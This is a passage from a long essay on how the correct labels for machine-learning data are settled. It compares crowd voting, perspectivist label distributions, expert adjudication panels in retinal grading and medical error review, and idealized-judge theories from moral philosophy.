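Averaged over the 12 relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' was 0.79. But the experts were more accurate on seven relations, and the crowd's lead comes from "associated with", on which it scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without that relation, the averages are 0.80 for the crowd and 0.84 for the experts. Whether experts should decide is a separate dispute, but all of these comparisons assume that there are correct answers. Calling the hemophilia label a mistake makes sense only if the sentence doesn't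 express causation, regardless of what the experts agree on.

*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) compared crowd and expert labels on 975 sentences. Each sentence had labels from 15 crowd workers and one expert. The experts were medical students who had just taken their licensing exam. The labels were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the labels include). For "causes", the crowd scored 0.91 and the experts 0.84. For "treats", the crowd scored 0.97 and the experts 0.91. Only the difference for "treats" was statistically significant.

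To compute those scores, Dumitrache and colleagues needed correct answers. They accepted the label wherever crowd and expert agreed, and adjudicated the rest themselves. They dropped 32 sentences for "causes" and 15 for "treats" because they couldn't reach a decision. Often the link between the two terms was too vague for a yes but too close for a no. These look like undetermined cases. As the researchers point out, dropping them removed sentences that CrowdTruth was designed to handle.

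Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, extended the comparison to four tasks and added majority voting.

| F1 | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Events in tweets | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |
| Events in news sentences | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Descriptions of sounds | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

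CrowdTruth beats majority voting on every task, but the study's design favors it. The researchers report its score at whichever threshold worked best on the test, and one of them alone decided every case where the crowd and the experts disagreed. When they used the experts' labels as the answer key instead, majority voting did about as well as CrowdTruth on the medical sentences, though CrowdTruth kept its lead on news and sounds. The comparison left out Dawid and Skene's method, which also improves on majority voting. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), which describes a later version, still lists a comparison with other methods that take disagreement into account as future work.

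In the sound task, whether two answers can both be right depends on the question. Workers listened to a recording and typed keywords. The researchers accepted every keyword from workers they hadn't excluded as spammers, so every method had perfect precision and the one that kept the most keywords scored highest. One worker heard a balloon popping where another heard a gunshot, and Dumitrache and colleagues count both as reasonable. Both are reasonable descriptions of what the recording sounds like, but at most one is right about what made the sound, and the person who made the recording probably knows what it was.

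### Hero in one decade, terrorist in the next

The seventh myth, "Once Done, Forever Valid", concerns relabels directly. Aroyo and Welty give a sentence about Osama bin Laden using his construction company's money to support fighters in Afghanistan against Soviet forces, and imagine annotators looking for mentions of terrorists. In the 1990s, they suggest, annotators would have labelled him a hero, and after 2001 a terrorist. They regard both labels as valid for their time. (This is a thought experiment, and they had only begun to investigate the seventh myth.)

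Whether these are two truths or a case of drift depends on details missing from the example. Suppose "terrorist" means someone who has organised attacks on civilians, and the label describes the man at the time of labelling. If he organised his first such attack between the two labels, the item has changed and both labels can be true, as with a code word that becomes offensive. If he organised one before the first label and the early annotators didn't know, their label was false and the new one is a correction. If the later annotators started counting support for the Afghan fighters as terrorism in itself, the relabel is drift.

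An annotator could call someone a "terrorist" without withdrawing the label "hero", because the two words aren't opposites. "Hero" expresses approval, while "terrorist" at least partly describes conduct.

"Two truths" fairly describes both the changed item and the drift, since in both cases the old label was true when annotators gave it. But it doesn't distinguish between them, and an engineer needs to know which one happened, because the original concept supports the new label if the man has changed but not if the concept has drifted. Aroyo and Welty recommend collecting new annotations continuously so that gold standards can adapt to changing times. That would keep the labels in line with current opinion whichever explanation is right, so it can't show which one is.

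### A relabel as a shift in opinion

CrowdTruth's central idea is now part of a broader approach called perspectivism. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) proposes this approach even for tasks that most people consider objective, such as medical decisions. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivism means collecting and analysing each annotator's label. Strong perspectivism means also using the separate labels to train or test models. Jigsaw would be practising weak perspectivism if it published all ten or more ratings behind each of its toxicity labels but still trained on the merged label. Training the model to predict how the raters divide, or what each of them would answer, would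 be strong perspectivism.

On the strong view, an item's label is the distribution of annotators' answers, and a relabel is a shift in that distribution. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators called a comment toxic in 2020 and 40 percent did in 2023. The majority label changes from toxic to non-toxic. If another comment goes from 95 to 65 percent, opinion has moved just as far, but the majority label stays the same. A third goes from 51 to 49 percent, and its majority label changes although opinion has barely moved. Anyone who compares only majority labels will notice the first and third changes and miss the second, so the distribution is the better record.

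It still doesn't show that the new label is better. First, the shift may be due to chance. If there were ten annotators in each year, 7 called the comment toxic in 2020 and 4 in 2023. If those 20 votes were shuffled at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least that much 37 percent of the time. With 100 annotators in each year and the same proportions, a difference that large would occur less than once in 10,000 shuffles.

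A real shift may come from better reading, new mistakes or drift, or from a change in who the annotators are, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another find the comment toxic. In 2020, 100 annotators come from the first group and 20 from the second, so 84 of the 120, or 70 percent, call it toxic. In 2023, 40 come from the first group and 80 from the second, so 48 of the 120, or 40 percent, call it toxic.

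There is some evidence that the choice of annotators matters this much in practice. Inel and colleagues also examined a task in which four groups, one each in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest and one international, labelled the emotions in short videos of faces. The groups' labels correlated poorly with one another. Each group supplied only two raters per video, so some of the difference is probably noise, but the contrast with the stable news-video task is large. In another of their datasets, researchers had repeated a set of word-similarity ratings after about 20 years, with different people on a different platform. If the ratings had changed, nobody could have told whether time, the people or the platform was responsible.

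Researchers have numerical measures for comparing distributions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, suggest several for testing models, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the share of annotators who choose label x and Q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the old detector gives the comment a 0.7 probability of being toxic and the new one gives it 0.4.

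| | Divergence from 2020 annotators (70/30) | Divergence from 2023 annotators (40/60) |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector (0.7) | 0 | 0.19 |
| New detector (0.4) | 0.18 | 0 |

Each detector is perfect when judged by the standard of its own year. The formula measures distance to a target, so someone has to choose the target before using it.

A relabel can be a correction on this view too, once it is settled whose responses the label measures. Suppose the label is the share of a forum's readers in June 2020 who would leave the discussion after reading the comment. If an early estimate of 70 percent came from a handful of the moderators' friends, and a proper sample of the same readers gives 40 percent, the new figure corrects the old one. But this returns to the view that each item has one correct label, with a percentage in place of a yes or no. That view suits the part of Jigsaw's definition about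 leaving a discussion, but not the diagnosis of a retina, because a 70/30 split among doctors describes the doctors rather than the retina.

### CrowdTruth still needs a notion of error

CrowdTruth excludes some annotators, which is an obvious difficulty for anyone who says that truth is relative. Dumitrache and colleagues answer that they only mean to find people who constantly disagree with others, not to penalize disagreement with the majority. They also check a sample by hand, and ask workers who answer "none" to explain why, so that "none" isn't the quickest answer.

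This answer works for a minority whose members agree with one another, but less well for one person who keeps noticing what everyone else misses, because that person's votes look like random clicks. Workers who share a mistake cause the opposite problem, since their agreement makes each of them look reliable. In the 2017 study, Dumitrache and colleagues describe a sentence about influenza treatments "such as antivirals and antibiotics", in which those two drug types were the highlighted terms. Some workers marked the relation between them as "treats", although neither drug treats the other. The sentence's scores count their votes as support for that reading.

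Fleisig and colleagues recommend filters that don't depend on agreement with other annotators, such as checking whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. They also point to control items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them. Both are sensible, but a control item has one correct label, so a perspectivist who uses one accepts the traditional view for at least part of the data. Counting votes is not enough to tell a mistake from a legitimate difference on the remaining items.

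### Whose views go into the distribution

A distribution of labels depends on who was asked. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large platform for paid online tasks, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. Many projects also let one person label as many items as they like, so a dataset can mostly reflect its busiest annotators. Matching annotators to the population on age, race and gender would only partly help. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that gender and education predict people's hate speech labels poorly, while their social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem predict them well.

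A representative sample of annotators isn't always the right one. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, in which only some people's views count. They would want all members of a community to help set its norms, but only people with medical training to label medical data. They also count lived experience as a kind of expertise, so members of a group that a slur targets might deserve more weight than others. They advise making this choice openly, whereas a project that just takes a majority vote makes it implicitly.

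They also argue that someone has to set bounds on acceptable disagreement. For a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels and "cat" isn't. The bounds for "toxic" are much harder to state, and projects often leave them unstated.

Labels depend on what annotators are asked as well as on who they are. In an experiment described by Fleisig and colleagues, people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less likely to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited. Similarly, if annotators in 2020 thought they were describing comments and annotators in 2023 thought they were deciding which comments to delete, the share of "toxic" labels could fall without any change in the comments or in what people find rude.

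A distribution of labels is useful when the right people answer the right question. For a relabel, though, both the people and the question have to match the original concept. A fairer sample of today's readers may be a worse guide to what "toxic" meant when annotators made the first labels.

### Should variation be kept for its own sake?

Some perspectivists value differing labels for more than the information they carry. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that preserving legitimate variation should be a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. Their main concern is preference data, which records people's choices between two answers from a language model and is used to train the model. They cite research that found disagreement on more than 30 percent of the examples in two such datasets and judged that pure annotation error explains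 less than a quarter of the disagreements. Training on a single merged label rewards a model for being decisive as much when people disagree as when they agree.

This is a strong argument about preferences, since two people who want different things from an answer may both be right about what they want. It is weaker for other labels. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 100 people judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a statement that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 were neutral and one said it contradicts the statement. The 17 may be right, since what holds generally needn't hold for electronics. The one who saw a contradiction probably made a mistake, and removing that label seems to lose nothing.

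Xu and colleagues would agree in principle, because they exclude errors from the variation they want to keep. They also acknowledge that reliably separating errors from legitimate variation remains difficult. Until someone can do it, we can't tell which labels a rule to preserve all legitimate variation covers. The rule also wouldn't settle whether a relabel is a correction, since people can have good moral reasons to give today's minority a say even if that minority's view wasn't part of the original concept.

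The individual labels are also worth keeping for a more practical reason. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a court, which issues one ruling but records the dissenting opinions for later use. Old annotations can be used in the same way. Suppose a retrained detector changes two comments from toxic to non-toxic, and that six of the original ten raters had called the first comment toxic, while all ten had called the second toxic. Four people working under the original instructions therefore gave the same answer as the new detector on the first comment. Nobody did on the second, so either all ten made the same mistake or the concept has changed. A later panel could not recover this difference if the individual ratings had been discarded.

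## The view that experts should decide

When the people who read a patient's photograph split 70/30, the clinic can't tell from the split who is right, but it still has to refer the patient or send them home. Many people in medicine therefore think those who know the subject best should choose the label, preferably after discussing it with one another.

Experts can see evidence that others miss. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina. An early sign is a microaneurysm, a bulge in a vessel that looks like a tiny red dot. An untrained annotator may overlook it, or mistake a speck of dust on the lens for one. CrowdTruth's lay workers did about as well as medical experts at reading sentences, but finding a disease in a photograph takes much more training.

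The argument for discussion is that a vote ignores the specialists' reasons. If one of three specialists spots a microaneurysm and the other two overlook it, the vote gives the wrong answer. In a discussion, the specialist who saw it can point it out and the others can look again. The two who missed it have no similar evidence to show, so discussion should help most when the mistake is an oversight.

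### From three opinions to one label

A typical panel protocol has five steps:

1. Each expert grades every item alone, so that nobody copies a colleague.
2. The organisers compare the grades. Items on which everyone agrees keep their grade, usually without discussion.
3. For the remaining items, the experts see one another's grades and reasons, and grade again.
4. They repeat step 3 until they agree or run out of rounds.
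5. If they still disagree, a deadlock rule decides.

Some projects resolve disagreements by a rule, without discussion. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and whenever they weren't unanimous, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* used two graders, added a third if the two disagreed about whether a disease was present, and took the median grade.

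The same opinions can produce different labels under different rules. If three graders answer "none", "none" and "severe", the majority and the median are both "none", but under the Egyptian rule a consultant decides. If they answer "none", "mild" and "severe", there is no majority, and the median is "mild", which only one of them chose.

A senior arbiter can add little accuracy over a third ordinary reader. Suppose that two readers answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 90 percent of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on the right answer for 81 percent of items, agree on the wrong answer for 1 percent, and split on 18 percent. If an arbiter who is also right 90 percent of the time settles the splits, overall accuracy is 81 + 0.9 × 18 = 97.2 percent, the same as a majority vote among three such readers. If the arbiter is right 95 percent of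 the time, it is 98.1 percent. Even a perfect arbiter can't raise it above 99 percent, because the arbiter never sees the items on which both readers are wrong. There are more of those items when the readers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three specialists and 1,813 photographs

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest example of what discussion can add. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. They then reviewed every image on which they disagreed, partly in live sessions, until all three accepted one grade. The test set had 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

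Krause and colleagues compared this consensus with the majority vote of the specialists' first, independent grades. The rows below show the grade by vote, and the columns show the grade after discussion.

| By vote | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,469 | 58 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 4 | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 118 | 13 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
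| Proliferative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Discussion changed the grade of 113 images, about 6 percent. It raised 97 grades and lowered 16, as we would expect if specialists miss lesions more often than they see ones that aren't there.

The line between mild and moderate matters most because patients at or above moderate need a referral. The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 images, but the vote had placed 25 of these below the line. The vote's sensitivity, the share of these 210 cases graded moderate or worse by vote, was therefore 185/210, or 88.1 percent. The three specialists' individual grades had sensitivities between 74 and 82 percent. In 22 of the 25 missed cases, the vote had been for no retinopathy.

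The weighted kappa between the vote and the consensus was 0.91. Like alpha, kappa compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce, and this version counts each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades. Here 86 images were one grade apart and 27 were two grades apart, which gives 86 × 1 + 27 × 4 = 194. Pairing the two sets of grades at random would give about 2,272, so

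κ = 1 − 194 / 2,272 = 0.91

That sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it is compatible with missing about one in eight of the images that called for a referral.

Krause and colleagues mention that the specialists had overlooked or misread lens artifacts and dust spots that look like microaneurysms, as well as red dots that could be either microaneurysms or small haemorrhages. The difference between those two can decide between a mild and a moderate grade. They give exact figures for a second vote, by three other ophthalmologists, which differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 images. A retina specialist reviewed those images and attributed 69 of the differences to missed microaneurysms and 39 to artifacts. In 33 of the artifact cases, the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade, presumably because they mistook an artifact for a lesion.

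These are the kinds of mistakes that a second look should fix, but all the figures treat the consensus as correct. The 88.1 percent measures how often three people's first opinions matched an opinion that the same three people formed later. If they had talked one another into 25 cases of disease that weren't there, the sensitivity would be the same. If all three made the same mistake on an image at the start, they never discussed it, and it counts as a success for both the vote and the consensus.

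Some indirect evidence suggests that the consensus was better. Krause and colleagues also trained a model to grade the photographs. A microaneurysm may fill only one pixel in an image 299 pixels wide, but about seven in one 779 pixels wide, so higher resolution should help the model find real ones. They scored the model by how often it ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised this score from 0.952 to 0.984 when the consensus was the standard, but by only about 0.01 when the vote was the standard. We would expect this difference if the consensus had picked up small lesions that the vote had missed.

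The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers had tuned the model on other images that specialists graded under the same protocol. For moderate or worse disease, the final model scored 0.986 against both standards.

### A panel can settle a case by making a rule

Besides pointing out lesions to one another, the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions of the grades. They had started with different ideas of where one grade ends and the next begins, and the official definitions didn't always help. For example, these left it unclear whether an image centred on the macula (the middle of the retina) and showing numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many of the specialists' disagreements disappeared once they had adopted the new definitions, which refined the official ones without contradicting them.

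So the 113 changed grades are probably a mixture, and the table of grades doesn't show which changes are corrections. A new grade corrects the old one when a specialist points out a missed haemorrhage. But when the panel decides how many haemorrhages count as severe, it may be answering a question that the original concept didn't settle.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that makes this rule-making explicit. Participants discuss a case that divides them, then jointly write a guideline for similar cases. Unlike the usual practice, this lets anyone check later whether a relabel depends on a guideline that didn't exist when the first label was given.

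### Other panels, same photographs

If a consensus were only the result of three particular people persuading one another, other panels should reach different verdicts. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* with five panels of three retina specialists, who all graded the same 499 images. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image around until everyone agreed, and two of these used a rubric for assessing individual features of the image. Agreement between each remote panel and the in-person panel, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.921 to 0.963.

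This is good evidence that a panel's verdict doesn't depend much on who sits on it. Separate panels agreed with one another at least as closely as Krause's vote agreed with the consensus of the same people, although the images were different and the comparison is rough. But panels with a kappa in this range can still miss referrals, and specialists with similar training can make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of diagnoses with autopsies showed.

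Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, repeated three grading procedures in full on photographs of 129 eyes: two readers with a senior adjudicator, a majority of three or more readers, and a single reader. All the readers had more than ten years' experience, and every procedure was reproducible, with a weighted kappa above 0.8. Majority rule gave the most consistent grades but left 11 percent of the images ungradable, compared with 1.5 percent for the other two. Domalpally and colleagues conclude that two readers with an adjudicator should be the gold standard. Consistent grades and few ungradable images are good reasons to choose a procedure for a clinical trial, but they don't show that its grades are right.

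Agreement of this kind also requires training in the scale, not just expertise in retinas. Poland has no widespread screening programme and no established training for graders. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists there graded 670 eyes and agreed unanimously on 385, nearly all of them healthy. They agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was above mild. Trained panels agree much more often, but training, like Hou's tighter criteria for offensive language, can raise agreement even if it teaches a different concept from the original.

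All of these numbers come from comparing graders with other graders. An outside check is sometimes possible, but Krause and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing it properly usually requires stereoscopic photographs or a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Their panel had only ordinary photographs, so it used hard exudates, fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling, as a proxy. Even if the three specialists correctly identified the deposits, they could be wrong about whether the patient had macular edema.

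### How 81 percent agreement can give an alpha of 0.05

Outside eye imaging, experts can agree much less than the reported percentage of agreement suggests. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They divided the answers into sections, and a group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked the sections that contained errors. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, also checked the sections.

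Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication. The human annotators had disagreed on 402, and in another 389 only GPT-5 had found an error. Most of the rest contained errors the researchers had tried to plant and everyone had missed. The medical adjudicators were 21 general practitioners, hired through Prolific at $130 an hour. Each worked alone, so the study tests individual expert arbiters rather than a panel that discusses cases.

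Two of these experts judged the same section in 114 cases. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they split on 22. They therefore agreed on 92 of 114 sections, or 81 percent. Alpha follows from the same counts:

D_o = 22 / 114 = 0.193

The 114 pairs contain 228 labels, of which 202 are "error" and 26 are "no error". The chance of drawing two different labels from this pool is

D_e = 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227) = 0.203

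α = 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 = 0.05

The experts agreed on 81 percent of the sections. They would have agreed on about 80 percent if each had ignored the text and answered "error" at random 89 percent of the time.

The counts don't show that the experts were guessing, because accurate experts could have produced them. If all 114 sections contain an error and each expert independently catches 89 percent of them, both experts should catch the error in about 89.5 sections, neither in 1.5 and only one in 23. Cecil and Freedman observed almost exactly these counts. The low alpha is therefore consistent with experts who are right nine times out of ten, as well as with experts who aren't reading at all. Alpha can be high only when experts consistently tell two kinds of item apart, and this pool may have contained hardly any of one kind.

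The counts show that one expert's "no error" is weak evidence. Of the 24 sections that at least one expert cleared, both cleared only 2. The interval around alpha is also wide, from −0.12 to 0.27. Nearly every section was included because someone or something had flagged a possible error, so we can infer little from the result about how often doctors would agree on an ordinary section.

Cecil and Freedman also hired 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. When two fact-checkers judged the same section, they agreed only 67 percent of the time. Yet their alpha, calculated with the same formula, is higher, at about 0.15, because they used the label "no error" more often, which lowered the agreement expected by chance.

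Another reason for caution about the 90 sections that both experts called wrong is that each expert, before giving a final answer, read the comments of whoever had reported an error. Experts who had seen no error, or who had said they would need to do some research, then got a question that began "Assuming the comments are correct". Experts reported an error in 65 percent of their first judgments, and in another 20 percent after reading the comments. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have misled the experts. Such a comment could easily mislead both experts in the same way.

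The two stages also used slightly different concepts of error. The first annotators were told that checking references wasn't part of the task, while the medical adjudicators were told that a reference to a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. If a section's only fault is an invented journal article, an annotator who didn't know it was invented followed the instructions by labelling the section correct. Changing that label to "error" is right only under the adjudicators' wider concept, so the change is drift. Some changes may be of this kind, since comments about citations accompanied 21 percent of the sections that the medical experts judged to contain errors.

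Cecil and Freedman then tried the method on an older dataset, MedExpert. GPT-5 reported errors in 65 sections that the dataset's annotators had not marked, and medical adjudicators confirmed 51 of them. One confirmed error concerned the use of stirrups during amniocentesis and may have been outside the scope of a dataset about clinical harm. Another, a claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the procedure, seems much more likely to be an error the annotators missed. Cecil and Freedman warn that their results are not an audit of MedExpert under its original definition, and more projects that correct other people's labels should include such a warning.

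Professional status was also a poor guide to who would find errors. Judged by the medical adjudicators' verdicts, the medical professionals in the first round caught 12 percent of the errors, the students 22 percent and the AI researchers 37 percent. The groups saw different sections, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the gap is that the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory.

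### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Discussion is easiest to assess when the right answer is known. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowd workers argue about a question in real time, over several turns. On a word-association task based on the game Codenames, it raised individual workers' accuracy from 66.7 percent to 98.8 percent. *Cicero* (2019) reported a gain of 16.7 percentage points on a task about relations expressed in sentences. Earlier systems, which showed workers a general justification for another answer but didn't let them reply, had gained 6.8 points. These workers weren't experts, but the results support the half of the expert view that concerns the value of discussion.

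In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied which disagreements go away when people discuss them. They gave crowd workers two tasks. One was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, without any definition of sarcasm. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, with official definitions to work from.

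Workers first labelled texts alone. The system then formed groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the text in writing, under pseudonyms, in two rounds. At the end, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group agreed on one of the two labels.

Whether a group resolved a disagreement depended heavily on the reasons for it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a resolution were about a ninth as high when every member of a group considered the case subjective as when none did. They were about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a vague definition, and about the same when everyone blamed contradictory evidence. After accounting for these causes, the researchers found that the sarcasm cases were no harder to resolve than the others.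 Workers said they reached agreement by pointing out overlooked details or by going back to the definition of having lived somewhere.

Discussion also made answers more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers, apparently because workers exchanged arguments. Workers who only reconsidered their label, or who only saw how the others had voted, didn't measurably improve, although those comparison groups were small (24 and 26 people).

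Another result favours experts. When more members of a group thought that a case needed someone with more expertise, any consensus the group reached was less likely to be right. Agreement among people who think they lack the expertise for a case is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Agreement without persuasion

People sometimes change their answer because they are outnumbered, or because one colleague is senior or stubborn. Schaekermann and colleagues describe earlier research in which requiring juries to be unanimous led to more conflict, more changes of mind, and more confidence in the final verdict. If having to agree makes people more confident, a panel's confidence is poor evidence that its answer is right.

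The Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, is meant to reduce this pressure. Experts send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator instead of meeting. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Schaekermann and colleagues kept workers anonymous but let them see all of one another's arguments.

The researchers also tested whether the majority simply won. Among groups that started two against one, about half ended up with the original majority's label. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discourages groupthink. I would be more cautious, because the other half includes both groups that the dissenter won over and groups that never agreed.

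The majority could put strong pressure on everyone and still win only half the time if many groups stayed deadlocked. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, since they expected a bonus only if the whole group gave the correct answer.

More surprisingly, groups in which one person wrote much more than the others resolved more cases than groups with balanced contributions. They were also right more often when they resolved a case with a known answer. Perhaps the person with the best argument had more to say. Unequal participation isn't in itself a sign that a verdict is bad.

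The retina panel raises the same puzzle. Its members clearly didn't just give in to the majority, because their consensus differed from the majority vote in 113 images. But one specialist's first grades had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final consensus, the same as the majority vote, while the other two had 0.82 and 0.80. That specialist may have been the best reader of the three or the most persuasive, and the figures fit both explanations. The five panels that Ali and colleagues compared make persuasion less of a concern, since dominant members with idiosyncratic views would have pulled separate panels in different directions. But the comparison can't rule out the influence of a view that the whole profession shares.

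### What counts as an expert standard in practice

Few projects use as many graders as the retina panels. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) examined the evidence for 36 AI products that analyse eye images and have regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. They found 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy. One person had graded the images in 17 percent of the datasets, two people in 26 percent, and three or more in 25 percent. The studies didn't specify the number of graders for the remaining third or so.

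Methods for handling disagreement varied just as much, and included discussion, majority votes, repeated rounds of review and senior arbiters. Most studies reported the graders' profession, but many described them only as "trained", "experienced" or "experts", without giving their years of practice or their familiarity with the particular task.

The choice of standard can change a product's apparent accuracy even when nothing else differs. Krause and colleagues tested an earlier version of their model on the same photographs against both standards, and it scored 0.952 against the specialists' vote and 0.942 against their consensus. The difference is small, but both standards came from the same three careful specialists. A retrained detector may therefore seem to have improved only because it was scored against a different kind of panel.

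A well-documented panel can show that informed judges who followed a stated protocol and heard one another's reasons now prefer one label. This is very useful when the label would otherwise likely rest on an oversight. But to call the new label a correction, engineers also need to know that the judges applied the original concept. Expertise doesn't guarantee this unless the concept was always whatever the experts take it to be.

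In the retina study, for example, specialists adjudicating the images used to tune the model called macular edema referable if there were hard exudates within two disc diameters of the centre of vision. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) For the test images, the limit was one disc diameter. Some of the specialists had started on the test images with the wider limit, so the panel went back over every possible case to apply the narrower one. A photograph with a single exudate one and a half disc diameters from the centre would therefore be referable in the tuning set but not in the test set, even if every specialist saw the exudate and agreed with both verdicts.

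## The view that an idealized labeler sets the standard

Every real panel is flawed in some way, so some philosophers use an imagined judge as the standard. On this view, the correct label for an item is the one a suitable judge would give with full information, enough time and no bias.

This view adds very little when the label is whether a retina is diseased. A judge with full information would already know the answer, so the view only requires the label to match the facts. The view is more useful for a concept like toxicity, which is partly about rudeness. It lets engineers say that everyone they asked was wrong, because an idealized labeler would have answered differently, without claiming that rudeness exists independently of anyone's response to it.

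### Five choices in one definition

The words "suitable", "full" and "enough" leave a lot open. Written as a function, the view is

correct label = V(x, J, I, P, t)

where x is the item, J the judge, I the information the judge has, P the procedure for reaching a verdict and t the date of the concept that the judge applies. The date is separate from the judge because someone living today can try to apply the concept of 2020, much as a court can read an old statute in the sense its words had at the time.

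An invented example is the comment "Somebody take the keyboard away from this clown", posted in reply to another user. An outsider who sees only those words, decides alone and applies Jigsaw's published definition as of 2020 would probably call it toxic. Changing any one of the five inputs can reverse that judgment.

| Input | Change | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The same words appear under a video of a cat walking on a piano | non-toxic |
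| Judge | A regular on a forum where everyone talks like this | non-toxic |
| Information | The two users are brothers, and the target joked back | non-toxic |
| Procedure | "Toxic" requires five votes out of five, and one judge dissents | non-toxic |
| Date | The judge applies a later concept that covers only attacks on groups | non-toxic |

The comment about the cat is a different item. Learning that the users are brothers clearly improves on the outsider's verdict. But changing the judge, voting rule or date adds no fact about the comment that the outsider missed, so someone has to decide which judge, rule and date count as ideal.

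In the 18th century, Adam Smith noticed the difficulty about judges. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his remark that a degree of politeness highly esteemed in Russia would be considered rude at the French court. A Russian and a French judge could know all the same facts and still disagree about whether someone was rude.

### From an all-knowing observer to a competent judge

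The best-known version of the view comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed it for ethics in 1952. As Ben-Moshe recounts, Firth held that to apply an ethical term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture them all vividly. Firth accepted that any plausible account of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

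Kawall (2013) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories* that ordinary people's moral judgments often go wrong because of false beliefs, missing information, inconsistency or bias in their own favour, so philosophers imagine an observer without those flaws.

The observer must be given only non-ethical facts, because an observer who was told which acts were right would have nothing left to judge. Likewise, a labeler judging a comment can be told who wrote it, what they meant, who read it and who then left the discussion, but not whether it is toxic.

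Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, had asked for much less. A competent judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and knowledge of the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, keeping an open mind and allowing for their own prejudices. Finally, the judge must be able to imagine what the competing interests mean to the people who have them.

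Even a competent judge's verdict counts only if it is what Rawls calls a considered judgment. It has to meet seven conditions:

- The judge has nothing to fear from the verdict.
- The judge has nothing personal to gain from it.
- The case is real, and preferably not especially difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
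- Competent judges have given the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
- The judge has not reached the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

Label adjudication rarely meets all of these conditions. The crowd workers Schaekermann and colleagues studied, for instance, stood to gain from agreeing with their group. More seriously, adjudicators mostly see difficult cases that have already divided people. If a third of competent judges decide a type of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, Rawls counts none of their answers as considered judgments.

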